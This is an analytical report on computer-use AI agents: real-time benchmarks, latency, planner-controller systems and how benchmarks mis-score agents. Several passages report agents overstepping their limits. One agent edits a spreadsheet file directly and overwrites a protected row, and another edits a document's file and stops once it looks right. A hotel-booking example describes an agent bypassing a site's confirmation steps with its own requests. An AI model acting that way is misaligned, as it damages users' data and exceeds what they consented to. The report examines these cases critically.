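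To find each button again, the system searches for a small picture of it near its old position. If that fails, it looks for a larger patch of the surrounding screen, and as a last resort it clicks at the same relative position on the monitor. After a click, it can check that the target of the next step has appeared. Song and colleagues recorded five tasks of 7 to 13 steps on a Mac, including creating a note and sending a message. All 50 replays worked, taking about 20 seconds on average.

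AppAgent-Claw is much faster and succeeds more often than a general agent, but only on a known task on the same machine with a similar screen layout. When the researchers switched the computer to dark mode, none of the small pictures matched, and the system found 95% of its targets by position alone. It still succeeded every time because nothing had moved. If a software update had rearranged the buttons, the same method could have clicked the wrong one. AppAgent-Claw is therefore useful for repeated work, such as a weekly report, but not for a program the user has never opened.

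Other tasks are hard to solve with code because they require accurate vision or dragging. GPT-5.5, the model most inclined to write programs, failed an interactive puzzle that it had to solve by dragging pieces, because its visual search and drags were unreliable. In a FreeCAD task, an agent wrote a script to build a bracket from an engineering drawing, but the script didn't help it read the drawing. The result looked right but scored only 0.35 because the main cylinder had the wrong diameter and the slots were off.

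In the worst outcomes, the code works but the user doesn't get what they asked for. In the purchase-order task, GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. In a presentation task, it watched a tutorial on an animation effect, then produced a series of finished images. These could look like the animation, but the user wanted slide objects they could keep editing.

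Ma and colleagues report similar cases on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine the screen and the command line. In one task, the agent had to standardise the headings in a document. Working alone, Qwen 3.7-Plus edited the file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored 0.00. With the manager and auditor, it applied the styles through LibreOffice and scored 0.89. The first score was zero partly because the task required the agent to work through the program. In a spreadsheet task, the direct edit did more tangible damage, leaving formula errors that appeared when the file was reopened.

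An office file contains connections that its appearance doesn't show. A heading style also feeds the table of contents, and a protected row may supply figures to another sheet. The program's own menus usually keep these connections intact, while an agent that edits the file with code instead has to know about all of them. This is a reason to use the screen even when code could do the task. In the system Ma and colleagues use, the manager chooses the screen or the command line for each subtask, and the auditor checks the file afterwards. This seems a sensible compromise, and it raised Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, against a baseline that could already use both the screen and the command line.

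A user who asks an agent to book a hotel room has agreed to whatever the booking page allows, but probably not to the agent searching the site's code and sending its own requests in the user's name. The page may require confirmation or show the cancellation terms before it accepts a booking, and a direct request can skip both. The pages on the benchmark's websites are also easier to bypass than those on many real sites. The benchmark's hotel site had internal addresses made for that task, and the team built its own sites partly to avoid the defences that real ones use against automated visitors.

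## Realtime-Bench: what happens when the screen does not wait

The desktop tests described so far mostly wait for the agent to act. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 50 tasks in which the right action can come too late, 30 on imitation websites and 20 in browser games. In one, the agent has to win a live auction without paying more than $3,600. In another, it has to steer a moving snake to five apples.

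### Three clocks

The team ran the tasks under three clocks. In real time, the website or game carries on while the model works. With the clock paused, the screen freezes until the model has chosen its action. The third clock moves forward by a fixed amount for every token the model writes, including hidden reasoning, however fast or slow the model's servers are:

delay = tokens written / (tokens per frame × frames per second)

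The benchmark sends one frame per second and counts every 64 tokens an agent writes as one second. If an agent sees the last cinema seat come free and writes 640 tokens before it clicks, the click lands ten seconds late and the agent misses the nine frames in between. Writing only the click, perhaps 30 tokens, would have delayed it by about half a second.

The drop in a model's score from the paused clock to the token clock shows the effect of the time it spends writing. Any further drop in real time comes mainly from the rest of the response, such as sending the screenshot, processing it and waiting for a server. This split is rough because some models write faster than the token clock's rate of 64 tokens a second. In one game, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 1,501 tokens in 12.5 seconds, or about 120 a second.

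### Knowing what to do, too late

GPT-6 Astra did best in real time, completing 44% of the tasks in its best run and 36% in all three runs. Tang and colleagues compared the clocks on six other models, four of which appear below. Each figure comes from a single run of 50 tasks, so one task is worth two percentage points.

| Model and reasoning effort | Clock paused | Time charged per token | Real time |
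|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high | 70% | 30% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 62% | 44% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high | 70% | 34% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 60% | 54% | 28% |
| Kimi K3, low | 60% | 24% | 18% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, low | 16% | 22% | 16% |

At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 35 tasks with the clock paused and 7 in real time. It could work out what to do in most of the tasks it failed in real time. Extra reasoning raised its score by 8 points with the clock paused but lowered it by 14 points in real time.

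Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort lost only six points because of the tokens it wrote, then another 26 in real time, so short answers don't solve the problem if each one still takes 2.7 seconds to arrive. GPT-Realtime-2, which OpenAI built for live conversation, scored the same in real time as with the clock paused, so its main problem is ability rather than speed.

Jev 1.13 is a starker example. This fast decision model, which picks from a list of possible actions instead of writing text, answered in about half a second but succeeded in all three runs on only 8% of tasks. Jev can't read screenshots, so it took only the web tasks, working from a text description, and the 8% appears to count the 20 games as failures, which makes the figure a little unfair. Even so, four of 30 web tasks is a poor result. OpenAI's decision model, which received screenshots, answered in 1.1 seconds and succeeded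 on 4%.

GPT-6 Astra, acting as a judge, sorted 2,326 failed attempts by main cause and attributed 41% to timing. Sometimes the model thought too long. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted that it had ten seconds to move but kept rechecking coordinates until time ran out. Sometimes the model missed a change. GPT-5.6 Sol closed two cancelled cruises to bookings, then moved on even though it had received a screen showing that one had reopened. Sometimes the model waited when it should have acted. In one case, Astra saw a gap in the road ahead with free road to the right, waited a second and crashed. The true share may be higher, because another 21% of failures were unfinished attempts, a category that includes those affected by slow servers.

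Realtime-Bench marked the clickable elements on each screenshot and listed what they did, which removed most of the difficulty of grounding. But it gave the models only one frame a second, against FDM-1's 30, and allowed only one action per frame. It tested no model trained on screen recordings, so it exposes a weakness in screenshot agents without showing that video-trained models do any better.

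### What the web tasks measure

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people online, who together made five attempts at each task. In the games, people succeeded 72.0% of the time and the best agent 31.7%. On the web tasks, people succeeded 7.3% of the time (11 of 150 attempts) and GPT-6 Astra 52.2%.

The researchers suggest that people needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. This can't be the whole explanation, since participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, and the text stayed beside the task. But they had to learn the website while being timed, and someone who handles cruise bookings for a living would surely do better than a first-time user. The agent also received a list of the page's controls and could enter a whole line of text in one action, while a person had to find the field and type.

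The web tasks therefore seem to measure how quickly someone can apply written rules to an unfamiliar screen before a deadline. This skill is useful in office work, and language models are very good at it, but it has little to do with reacting to movement, which the games test. The overall score hides this difference. Across all 50 tasks, people succeeded about 33% of the time and Astra about 43%, which on its own would suggest that agents have already overtaken people at real-time work.

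### Whether the gap to people is closing

An older benchmark suggests that agents may not stay as far behind people as they are in the game results. *WebGames* (Thomas, Chan and colleagues, February 2025) contains more than 50 browser challenges chosen to be easy for people and hard for machines, such as dragging sliders to exact positions, hovering over menus, solving mazes and playing small arcade games. Twenty people averaged 95.7%. GPT-4o, the best general model tested, scored 41.2%, and OpenAI's own web agent scored 43.1%. Later that year, one agent reached about 85%, which cut the gap with people from more than 50 points to about 11.

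Some of the original gap had nothing to do with ability. Claude, for example, refused to tick a box confirming that it was human. Most of the challenges also wait for the player, so rapid progress on them doesn't imply rapid progress on timed tasks. But Realtime-Bench shows a sign of that too, since at low effort GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 18% in real time and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 42%. The claim that the gap isn't closing is wrong for ordinary web interaction and doubtful for timed work, although nobody has published a series of scores long enough to show the trend in fast games.

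### Slowing the game down

*GYM-ANYTHING-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested Astra with the clock paused, which Realtime-Bench did not do. It used its own set of 100 small games and also ran them in slow motion. In one game, the player enters a code on a keyboard that keeps rotating, so each key has moved by the time the click arrives.

| Speed of the game | GPT-6 Astra, highest effort |
|---|---|
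| normal | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 57% |
| paused while the model thinks | 75% |

Slowing a game by a factor of 16 helps the model as much as making the model 16 times faster, so response time accounts for most of Astra's failures. But even when the game ran 64 times slower, the score stayed 18 points below the paused one, perhaps because the model also has trouble reasoning about things that keep moving.

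One author played 20 of the games without having seen them before and won nine, taking 2.2 minutes on average, while Astra took 7.2. The sample is very small, and a researcher who designs such games is not a typical player. Coding agents built the games to be hard for slow agents, and other agents checked them for shortcuts, such as a brake that would stop the moving parts. A score of 9% is therefore weak evidence of how often timing would matter in an accounts department.

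The researchers then let Astra write programs that could take screenshots and click, and its score at normal speed rose from 9% to 31%. On the rotating keyboard, its program searched each screenshot for the right key and clicked it within 200 milliseconds. GPT-5.5 used the same approach in OSWorld 2.0's dinosaur game. The approach works when a simple program can recognise what matters on the screen and the model knows in advance what to look for.

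Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison in *GameWorld*, using 34 existing browser games. Their main benchmark pauses the game while the model thinks, so that scores reflect the quality of its decisions. A variant, GameWorld-RT, lets the game keep running. They found that speed and correctness are hard to separate in this variant, because the character may already be off the platform when a good move comes two seconds late.

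### When the right click misses

A slow response can fail in several ways, some much easier to repair than others. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) records four moments in each step: when the screen changes, when the agent can see the change, when it commits to an action, and when the program receives that action. A notification can vanish before the agent sees it. The agent can act on an old picture when a newer one is available. The screen can change after the agent has committed, or the action can arrive after the deadline.

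Chen and Wang's clearest experiment uses a balloon drifting across the screen. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters took several seconds to process a screenshot, then clicked where the balloon had been. When the balloon moved at four pixels a second or faster, the model missed every time. The researchers then kept the model and its response time the same but moved the click to the balloon's latest position just before sending it, which raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

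Asking the model again with a new screenshot made things worse when the balloon kept moving. At two pixels a second, the original click still hit every time, but a second round of reasoning took so long that every click missed. Asking again did work when the target jumped once and then stayed still.

Chen and Wang built a controller, Chronotope, that either keeps a pending action, updates it, or requests a new decision, as needed. Chronotope cut the 27-billion-parameter model's median response time by 85.5% compared with the open agent software Agent S3, largely by avoiding extra model calls. With eight seconds to respond, the success rate was 100% for Chronotope and 0% for Agent S3.

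This is strong evidence that the harness can cause a miss even when the model chose correctly. But the five test tasks are very simple, and the updates are specific to each one. Someone had to specify in the software that a balloon can move while the intention to click it stays the same. If a trading signal flips from buy to sell, moving the click doesn't help, because the decision is now wrong.

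### The two-second pause

Most harnesses also include a deliberate pause. After each action, the standard OSWorld software waits two seconds so that menus can open and pages can load before the next screenshot. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that this pause makes up 72% to 79% of the delay between an action and the next screenshot.

To remove it, the team built a faster connection that returns a screenshot within 28 milliseconds of an action and tried it with GPT-6 Astra on 50 OSWorld tasks. The time spent on the computer's side, excluding waits the model asked for, fell from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task time rose from 89.5 seconds to 99.0. Astra would open a Save As window, receive a screenshot taken before the window had appeared, and need another 5.8 seconds to ask for a new one. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that the model has never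 practised on a desktop this fast, so training might let it benefit from the speed.

The pauses were a small part of the total time. Even in the standard set-up, the computer's side took only about 14% of it, and the model and its software took the rest. Batching actions mattered more. When the team limited Astra at its highest effort to one action per response, its score stayed the same, but the average task time rose from 127 seconds to 183. Realtime-Bench imposes the same limit on all models, which probably lowers their real-time scores by an unknown amount.

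### Watching the screen between steps

Several groups have tried keeping the screenshot agent and adding a component that watches the screen while the agent thinks. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses NightWatch, a model with 0.8 billion parameters that follows the screen at ten frames a second. It answers fixed questions, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether the page is still loading. Based on the answers, simple rules interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel an action whose target has gone, or take the next screenshot as soon as the page settles.

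In a colour-matching game, for example, the agent took 5.8 seconds to choose the cyan square, and by then the squares had rotated. NightWatch cancelled the click, which would have landed on orange, and the agent solved the task on its next attempt.

With a large model as the agent, NightWatch cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning by 33% on 100 OSWorld tasks. The total time fell by only 8%, from 666 seconds to 615, because calls to the model took most of the time. The success rate was about the same, 68.0% compared with 66.3%. On 49 web tasks where the page changes by itself, the success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%, a difference of about two tasks and close to the variation between runs. With a smaller agent, the success rate on these tasks didn't change.

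Cancelling outdated clicks still seems worth doing. When Su and colleagues turned cancellation off, the share of actions whose target had changed before the click rose from 3.6% to 15.9%. But they point out that if the screen changes faster than the model can produce an answer, every answer is out of date when it arrives, and restarting only produces another outdated answer.

*Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) focuses on what the agent misses rather than on when it acts. Its software samples the screen about three times a second between steps, transcribes any speech and adds the new pictures and text to the agent's next observation. The agent also writes a short description of what it saw, which stays in its history after the pictures are removed. One task asks how many reviews in a rotating display contain the word "excellent". Each screenshot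 shows at most one review, but the agent can use its notes to count them.

Li and Shi report gains of up to 48 percentage points on 100 browser tasks, without retraining any model. Many of those tasks involve speech, which an ordinary screenshot agent can't hear. When Su and colleagues removed the method's text list of page elements and reran it on the 49 tasks without sound, it scored 37.4%, slightly below the plain agent. Background observation therefore seems most useful for sound and for information the agent has to remember. Li and Shi didn't design it for fast reactions, and the extra processing can make an agent worse at games.

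### How much belongs to the model

On ordinary desktop software, the harness wastes some time but probably causes few failures. NightWatch cut the time spent outside the model's reasoning by a third and hardly changed the score. Removing the two-second pauses made Astra slower.

On moving screens, the model accounts for most of the gap. Aggarwal and Welleck cut the delay between sending an action and receiving the next screenshot to under 50 milliseconds, but Astra still scored 9% at normal speed and 75% with the game paused. Fixed waits can't explain that difference. Letting the same model write its own fast programs recovered 22 of the 66 points, so I roughly estimate that better software around the model could close a third of the gap. That estimate comes from one model on one set of games. For simple pointing, where a program can track the target, Chen and Wang's results suggest that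 better software could close a much larger share.

The model's share isn't all due to the screenshot design, either. A screenshot agent is slow partly because it writes out its reasoning, which lowered Claude Opus 5's score on Realtime-Bench by up to 40 points. It is also slow because a large model takes time to process a picture and return even a short answer, which seems to be what hurt Gemini 3.8 Flash at low effort. Faster servers or a smaller model would reduce the second delay without training on video.

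The improvement needed is large. The games had to run 16 times slower for Astra to score 48%, about the same as the researcher who played 20 of them at full speed. A 16-fold speed-up would cut a ten-second action to about 0.6 seconds. People playing the games acted every 0.87 seconds on average.

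## Systems that pair a slow planner with a fast controller

A large model can set the goals while a much smaller model processes every frame and controls the movement. The developer then doesn't have to make the large model 16 times faster to keep up with a moving screen. Figure's Helix and NVIDIA's GR00T N1 already use this design in robotics, pairing a slow model that interprets the scene with a fast one that moves the body.

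*TaskFrame* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, October 2026), led by Tencent's ARC Lab, applies the pairing of a slow planner with a fast controller to mouse and keyboard control. It describes a Minecraft player made of two models.

### How TaskFrame divides the work

| | Planner | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | one picture of the game and the user's request | the last 21 frames, its own recent actions and the current goal |
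| Runs | once per request | 20 times a second |
| Produces | an ordered list of simple goals | key presses, mouse buttons and camera movement |
| Starting model | Qwen3.5-9B, a vision-language model | another team's game-playing model |
| Main training data | about 40,000 examples of goals broken into steps | about 100 hours of recorded human play |

Given a request such as "collect oak logs across the river", the planner writes out the steps and ends each with a special token. The system saves the planner's internal state at that token as a list of numbers called a goal embedding. The controller receives only the current step's embedding, not its text. In a 20-second fight, the planner runs once and the controller runs 400 times.

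The team trained the system in three stages. The planner first learned to imitate annotated plans, then practised with reinforcement learning:

reward = 0.3 × count score + 0.7 × order score

The count score falls as the number of steps moves away from the annotated number. The order score is zero unless the two numbers match. When they match, 80% of the order score depends on necessary orderings, such as collecting wood before making planks, and 20% on matching the recorded player's order where either order would work. A plan that gets everything right except the optional orderings scores 0.86 overall. A plan with three steps instead of four scores about 0.23.

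In the second stage, the controller learned by behaviour cloning to predict the recorded players' actions, with an ordinary Qwen model supplying the goal embeddings. In the third stage, the trained planner replaced that model, and the planner and controller were trained together to predict the actions, so the planner's embeddings could change to suit the controller.

### What each part contributes

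In live play, TaskFrame killed the target animal or monster in 51% of attempts. JARVIS-VLA-7B, a single vision-language model that issues keyboard and mouse actions directly, did so in 31%. The two were about equal at mining blocks placed around the player, at 96% and 100% respectively. The models differ in size and training data, so the fighting result doesn't prove that separating the planner from the controller caused the gain.

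These live tests also involve little planning, because an instruction like "attack and kill the cow with a sword" is already a single step. Wang and colleagues tested the planner separately, on 250 questions about the order of steps. It got 40.0% right, compared with 23.2% for the model it started from and 46.8% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Choosing an order at random would get about 20% right. Nobody has yet shown the planner and controller completing a long task together.

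Another test compared different arrangements on recorded play, with a high-level goal for each clip. The scores are F1 for key presses, averaged over the keys.

| Arrangement | F1 |
|---|---|
| Controller without a goal | 0.16 |
| Planner alone | 0.21 |
| Both, linked by text | 0.24 |
| Both, linked by goal embeddings (TaskFrame) | 0.27 |
| Controller with human-annotated goals | 0.29 |

The planner and controller together performed better than either alone. Human-annotated goals improved results only slightly, so most of the remaining error lies in the controller. Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage of embeddings over text to joint training, but the controller in the text version had also missed the third stage of training, so the test doesn't show that embeddings are a better way to connect the planner to the controller.

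Live fights confirmed that the controller uses its goal. Success fell from 51% with the correct goal to 25% with no goal and 13% with the wrong one. The paper shows that the two models can work together, but it gives no response times for either, so it doesn't show how much time dividing the work saves.

### Controllers for ordinary software

The team left inventory and crafting screens out of the controller's training data, although these are the parts of Minecraft most like office software. The controller also shrinks each frame to 256 by 256 pixels and compresses it to a single token, which keeps far too little detail to read a spreadsheet.

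Steelman Labs is building a fast controller for ordinary programs and aims to match human reaction speed. It calls the controller a "System 1", after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for quick, automatic thinking. The company has released a video of a prototype operating a live interface, but no success rates, reaction times or account of how it trains the controller.

In an earlier design for ordinary software, described on the blog sdan, GPT-5 decides what to click, for example "the blue Submit button at the bottom", and a small vision model finds its coordinates. This makes grounding cheaper, but both models work from the same screenshot, so the agent can't react faster than GPT-5 can answer.

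Simular, which makes desktop agents, has a prototype that uses several small programs in place of one controller. *Co-work play* (Lim, 2026) describes how a language model writes these programs, which find objects, choose a direction or press keys. The programs communicate through shared memory, and the language model improves them by reviewing recordings of earlier rounds. After about ten rounds of revision, or an hour of play, the system could chase and dodge opponents in the shooter Doom at normal speed on a laptop. Lim also shows the system doing several small web tasks in parallel, but gives no success rates for either demonstration.

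### Fast models that choose from a list

TypeSafe and OpenAI sell models that answer quickly because they don't write text. A program supplies the situation and a question with a fixed set of answers, and the model returns a probability, a choice or a score. While filling in the web form, a program could ask whether the page has finished loading, or which of five fields is for the surname.

*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), by TypeSafe's founder, describes the company's model, Jev. Jev produces all its answers at once instead of one token at a time, and TypeSafe trained it to give probabilities that match how often it is right. The company reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds, mostly measured from laptops on the West Coast, where its servers are. Almeida also writes that Jev "can't hallucinate". It can't return an answer outside the list of allowed answers,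 but it can choose the wrong one. It completed few of Realtime-Bench's tasks.

OpenAI's competing service, the Decisions API, uses the existing GPT-6 Luna. 智东西's *OpenAI给GPT-6装上“快脑”！100毫秒做决策，API全面开放* (2026) relays product lead Nikunj Handa's account that the team changed how the model runs instead of training a new one. Some responses that had taken one to three seconds now take 100 to 180 milliseconds. In a test quoted in *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), one customer, the software company Box, chose the next step for 30 insurance certificates about five times faster, with the same accuracy. The test was small, but it at least measured both speed and accuracy on real work.

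Neither product is a controller in TaskFrame's sense. Jev takes only text, as Willison (2026) notes in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, so other software has to describe the screen to it. Something else must also list the options and move the mouse. Even a 100-millisecond response time spans three frames at 30 frames a second. That is fast enough to dismiss a pop-up but slow for guiding the mouse during a drag.

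Fast models can also have poor timing. Tang and colleagues found that Jev, OpenAI's decision model and Gemini 3.8 Live almost never failed by thinking too long, but 26.1% of their failures came from misjudging whether to act or wait. That was about twice the share for other models at low reasoning effort.

### Where the split can fail

TaskFrame plans only from the first image. It relies on outside software to signal when a goal is complete, and it doesn't replan after a failure. In OSWorld 2.0's purchase-order task, where a manager changes the rules partway through, it would keep following the old rules.

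Running the planner more often would help, but each plan would still be based on an old screen. If the planner took six seconds to respond, TaskFrame's controller would carry out 120 actions in the meantime. The system also has to determine when it needs a new plan. A small model can detect a new dialog box, as NightWatch does, but it may not recognise that a chat message has changed the budget.

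The controller's limited knowledge is also a problem. When TaskFrame had to find stone before mining it, it failed every time, while JARVIS-VLA-7B succeeded in 17% of attempts. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the controller's one-second memory and the lack of searching in its training data. The desktop equivalent might be a message that the user's session has expired. A controller trained only to move and click would have no basis for deciding whether to log in again, and might keep clicking on a form that no longer works.

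Finally, the embedding passed from planner to controller can lose detail. Hiding the picture from TaskFrame's planner cut success in fights from 51% to 31%, which suggests that the embedding normally carries useful visual information as well as the instruction. Some of that drop may have occurred because the planner had always had a picture in training. But training doesn't require the embedding to preserve exact values, so an office system would probably need to pass text as well.

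Text also makes supervision easier because a person can read the plan. TaskFrame's controller, however, acts on the numbers behind the plan's text, and the two could differ.

### Will a single model become fast enough?

Recent models finish desktop tasks much faster than earlier ones. Aggarwal and colleagues timed several models on the same 50 OSWorld tasks and infrastructure, and their scores include partial credit.

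| Model and reasoning effort | Score | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, low | 33.6% | 492 seconds |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, medium | 57.6% | 268 seconds |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 seconds |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 seconds |

Gemini 3.8 Flash took less than half as long as the older model at medium effort and scored far higher. The older model became faster when it reasoned more, because it needed 32.5 steps on average instead of 56. At low effort, it kept repeating actions that didn't work. Quick actions save no time if many are wrong, which is a good argument against handing routine steps to a controller that can't reason.

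Long office tasks may not need a fast controller. On a selection of OSWorld 2.0 tasks, Astra at high effort earned a partial score of 75.0% in about 15 minutes per task. A skilled person typically needs much longer, so mistakes are a bigger problem than speed on these tasks.

The Decisions API is also evidence for the single-model view. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Luna answers up to ten times faster through the API than through the ordinary service. One model might therefore do both jobs, reasoning at length when it has time and answering briefly when it doesn't. Tang and colleagues propose training models to choose between the two themselves. In Tetris, for example, a model could compare positions while a piece is high above the stack and decide quickly as it gets close.

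None of this yet shows that a single model can control continuous movement. The timings in the table measure whole tasks on screens that mostly don't change until the agent acts, and the Decisions API speeds up only choices from a list. Aggarwal and Welleck found that raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to the highest setting improved its score from 58% to 66% on games altered to remove the need for quick reactions. On the real-time versions, the score rose only from 8% to 9%. Steelman Labs adds that running the screenshot loop ten times faster would just fill the model's context faster, though FDM-1's video compression suggests that this problem can be solved.

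A separate controller is therefore most justified for games, drawing and video editing, where the right movement depends on what happened a fraction of a second ago. For forms and spreadsheets, a single model already looks fast enough for background work, and splitting it into a planner and a controller would add new ways to fail.

### Who gets the credit

If a system's planner learned from text and its controller learned from video, its success would partly support both approaches. But many fast controllers aren't trained on video, so how much credit each approach deserves depends on what the planner and controller learned from.

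| System | Source of the fast part's skill | What success would support |
|---|---|---|
| TaskFrame | recorded human play | both approaches, in part |
| GPT-6 Astra writing its own game scripts | the language model's programming ability | starting from a language model |
| A planner using OpenAI's Decisions API | an existing general model | starting from a language model |
| Simular's prototype | scripts and small vision models | mainly starting from a language model |
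| Steelman Labs' controller | not disclosed | unclear until the company describes its training |

TaskFrame supports only part of the case for video. Its controller learned from about 100 hours of recordings that included every key press and mouse movement. That supports the idea that a controller can learn from continuous human behaviour, but not Standard Intelligence's larger claim that millions of hours of automatically labelled video can teach a model to use any program. A planner-controller pair would support that claim if its controller learned mainly from such video and the same planner did clearly worse with a controller trained without it.

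## Tests and deployments that would tell the approaches apart

Most of the results so far are consistent with either approach. Claude's 86% on short desktop tasks shows that screenshot agents work well there, but nobody has given a video-trained model comparable resources. The gear FDM-1 made shows that a model can learn a mouse operation from video, but not that a screenshot agent would have failed to make it. To settle the dispute, the two sides need tests for which they predict different results and record those predictions beforehand.

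The screenshot bet is that a general vision-language model with some targeted training will reach general computer control first, and that pretraining on huge amounts of screen video would add little. The video bet is that such pretraining gives a large advantage that ordinary upgrades to general models won't match. Standard Intelligence backs a stronger version of the video bet, in which the model doesn't start from a language model. A result could support the video bet but count against this stronger version.

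### Five tests

The thresholds in the table are rough, but fixing them in advance stops either side from reinterpreting the result.

| Test | If the screenshot bet is right | If the video bet is right | Against the screenshot bet | Against the video bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A successor to FDM-1 takes a standard desktop test | It scores far below general models, mostly because of wrong decisions | It reaches the human level, about 72%, once it can follow instructions | It matches general models | It stays below 30% after instruction training and a much larger training run |
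| One base model, trained with and without screen video at equal compute | The two versions differ by a point or two | The video version does clearly better, especially in rare programs | The video version finishes at least 10 points more tasks | The versions tie, or the one without video wins |
| Unseen CAD or video-editing software, with scripting switched off | General knowledge carries over, and screenshot agents lead | Practice at continuous movement carries over, and the video-trained model leads | The video-trained model leads by 10 points or more | A screenshot agent matches or beats it |
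| Tasks in real time | Faster general models close the gap with people | Only models trained on continuous video come close to people | A video-trained model reaches human scores while general models stall | A general model reaches human scores first |
| Cost and time per finished task | High success rates keep down the cost of checking | A small, fast model does routine work far more cheaply | The video-trained model does the same work for a tenth of the cost | Failures and checking wipe out the saving |

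Even a successor to FDM-1 that could follow instructions would do badly under OSWorld's usual settings. A model that acts in every frame would reach the 100-step limit after about 3.3 seconds of work. The standard two-second pause after each action would make five small mouse movements take ten seconds. About 8% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, according to a review of the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI. The agent is supposed to declare them infeasible, so a model that outputs only mouse and keyboard events would need a way to do that. A fair test would set its limits in minutes and dollars and let each developer supply a harness.

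In the equal-compute test, the version without video has to use the same compute for other training. Otherwise any gain might come from the extra training rather than the video, as it might have for VideoAgentTrek. A third version, trained on still frames from the same videos with the same action labels, would show whether continuous movement helps or the model just benefits from more examples.

The size of the test depends on the difference it has to detect. For two models that score around p, the number of attempts each needs to reveal a difference of d is roughly

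n = 2 × 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

At a score of 85%, detecting a 10-point difference would take about 100 attempts per model. Detecting a one-point difference, about what the earlier tutorial experiments suggest for a strong model, would take nearly 10,000, or 27 runs through all of OSWorld's tasks. A laboratory could do that many, but a single published run wouldn't be enough to distinguish a small benefit from none.

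It is also hard to find software that is new to both models. A video-trained model may have seen tutorials for the program, and a language model has probably read the manual. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) lists existing tests for this kind of work, including CADWorld for engineering design and DeskCraft for image, video and 3D production, but a public test of familiar programs isn't enough. A tester could use a program released after both models finished training, or take an open-source editor and change its menus, icons and shortcuts.

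The test should disable scripting because writing a CAD script mostly tests programming. The checker also has to enforce any method the task specifies. Dong and colleagues warn that checking only the finished file would give credit for an equivalent part built with the wrong tools.

*OSWORLD 2.0* distinguishes two kinds of timed tasks. In one, what the user needs changes midway, for example when a new message arrives. In the other, only the picture changes between the agent's observation and its action. Training on continuous video should help much more with the second kind, so a combined score would hide the effect. The tester would also have to supply a continuous stream of frames, because Realtime-Bench's rate of one frame and one action per second would remove most of a video-trained model's advantage.

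Dong and colleagues propose a measure for controls that appear only briefly:

slack = (R − r + 1) / R

Here R is the number of chances the benchmark gives the agent to see and use the control, and r is the chance on which it acts correctly. If a button stays up for ten chances and the agent clicks on the fourth, its slack is 0.7. A miss scores zero. The measure doesn't depend on hardware, so it is useful for comparing judgement. It is unsuitable on its own for comparing the two approaches, because speed is a large part of the advantage claimed for video-trained models. Dong and colleagues pair it with the share of deadlines missed in real time.

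Dong and colleagues also want the cost per finished task to include verification, which could erase FDM-1's price advantage. FDM-1's estimated running cost is less than four cents for a half-hour attempt. If, for illustration, one attempt in 20 succeeded, the model would cost about 70 cents per finished task, but checking would add $300 if each attempt took $15 worth of a person's time to check. With the same checking, Simular's agent would cost about $108 per finished task on OSWorld 2.0. Cheap attempts save money overall only when a program can do the checking or when most attempts succeed.

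### How scores mislead

Dong and colleagues re-examined 150 agent attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The review found that 15.3% of the attempts had been wrongly marked as failures. In 10.7%, the agent had done the task but the checker rejected it, and in 4.7% the task was broken. On OSWorld, the share wrongly marked was 17.5%, or ten of 57 attempts. One task required the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine with no battery.

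These figures are approximate. On the 104 attempts that all four sets of reviewers judged, their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The audit also covered only attempts marked as failures, so it doesn't measure how often a benchmark passes an agent that didn't do the work.

Such errors matter more as scores rise. If, for example, a weak agent failed 60% of OSWorld's tasks and 17.5% of those failures were marked wrongly, faults in the test would have cost it about 10 points. A much better agent would meet many of the same faults, and they could account for most of the 14 points that separate Claude Fable 5 from a perfect score. A video-trained model that scored 84% might therefore be just as capable as Claude Fable 5.

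Comparisons of OSWorld scores over time are unreliable because the tasks keep changing. Epoch AI found that the maintainers had changed the instructions of about 10% of the tasks since the July 2025 repair. Another 10% or so rely on live websites, and one of these depends on the exact layout of a TripAdvisor page. Anyone who tests a video-trained model on OSWorld in 2027 should run a current screenshot agent alongside it rather than compare it with an old score.

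A developer may also report results for only some of a benchmark's tasks. *Work2Skill* (Liao, 2026) reports gains of 3.11 to 7.50 points from written skills on 286 of OSWorld-Verified's usual 361 tasks. If the skills made no difference to the other 75, the largest gain would fall to 5.9 points across the full set. A subset can be legitimate, but the tester should choose it before seeing any results.

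Partial credit could make either approach look better at finishing tasks than it is. A video-trained model might open the right program and draw most of a part, while a screenshot agent might fill in nine fields of a form correctly and get the tenth wrong. GPT-6 Astra's partial-credit score on OSWorld 2.0 therefore can't be the baseline for completed tasks.

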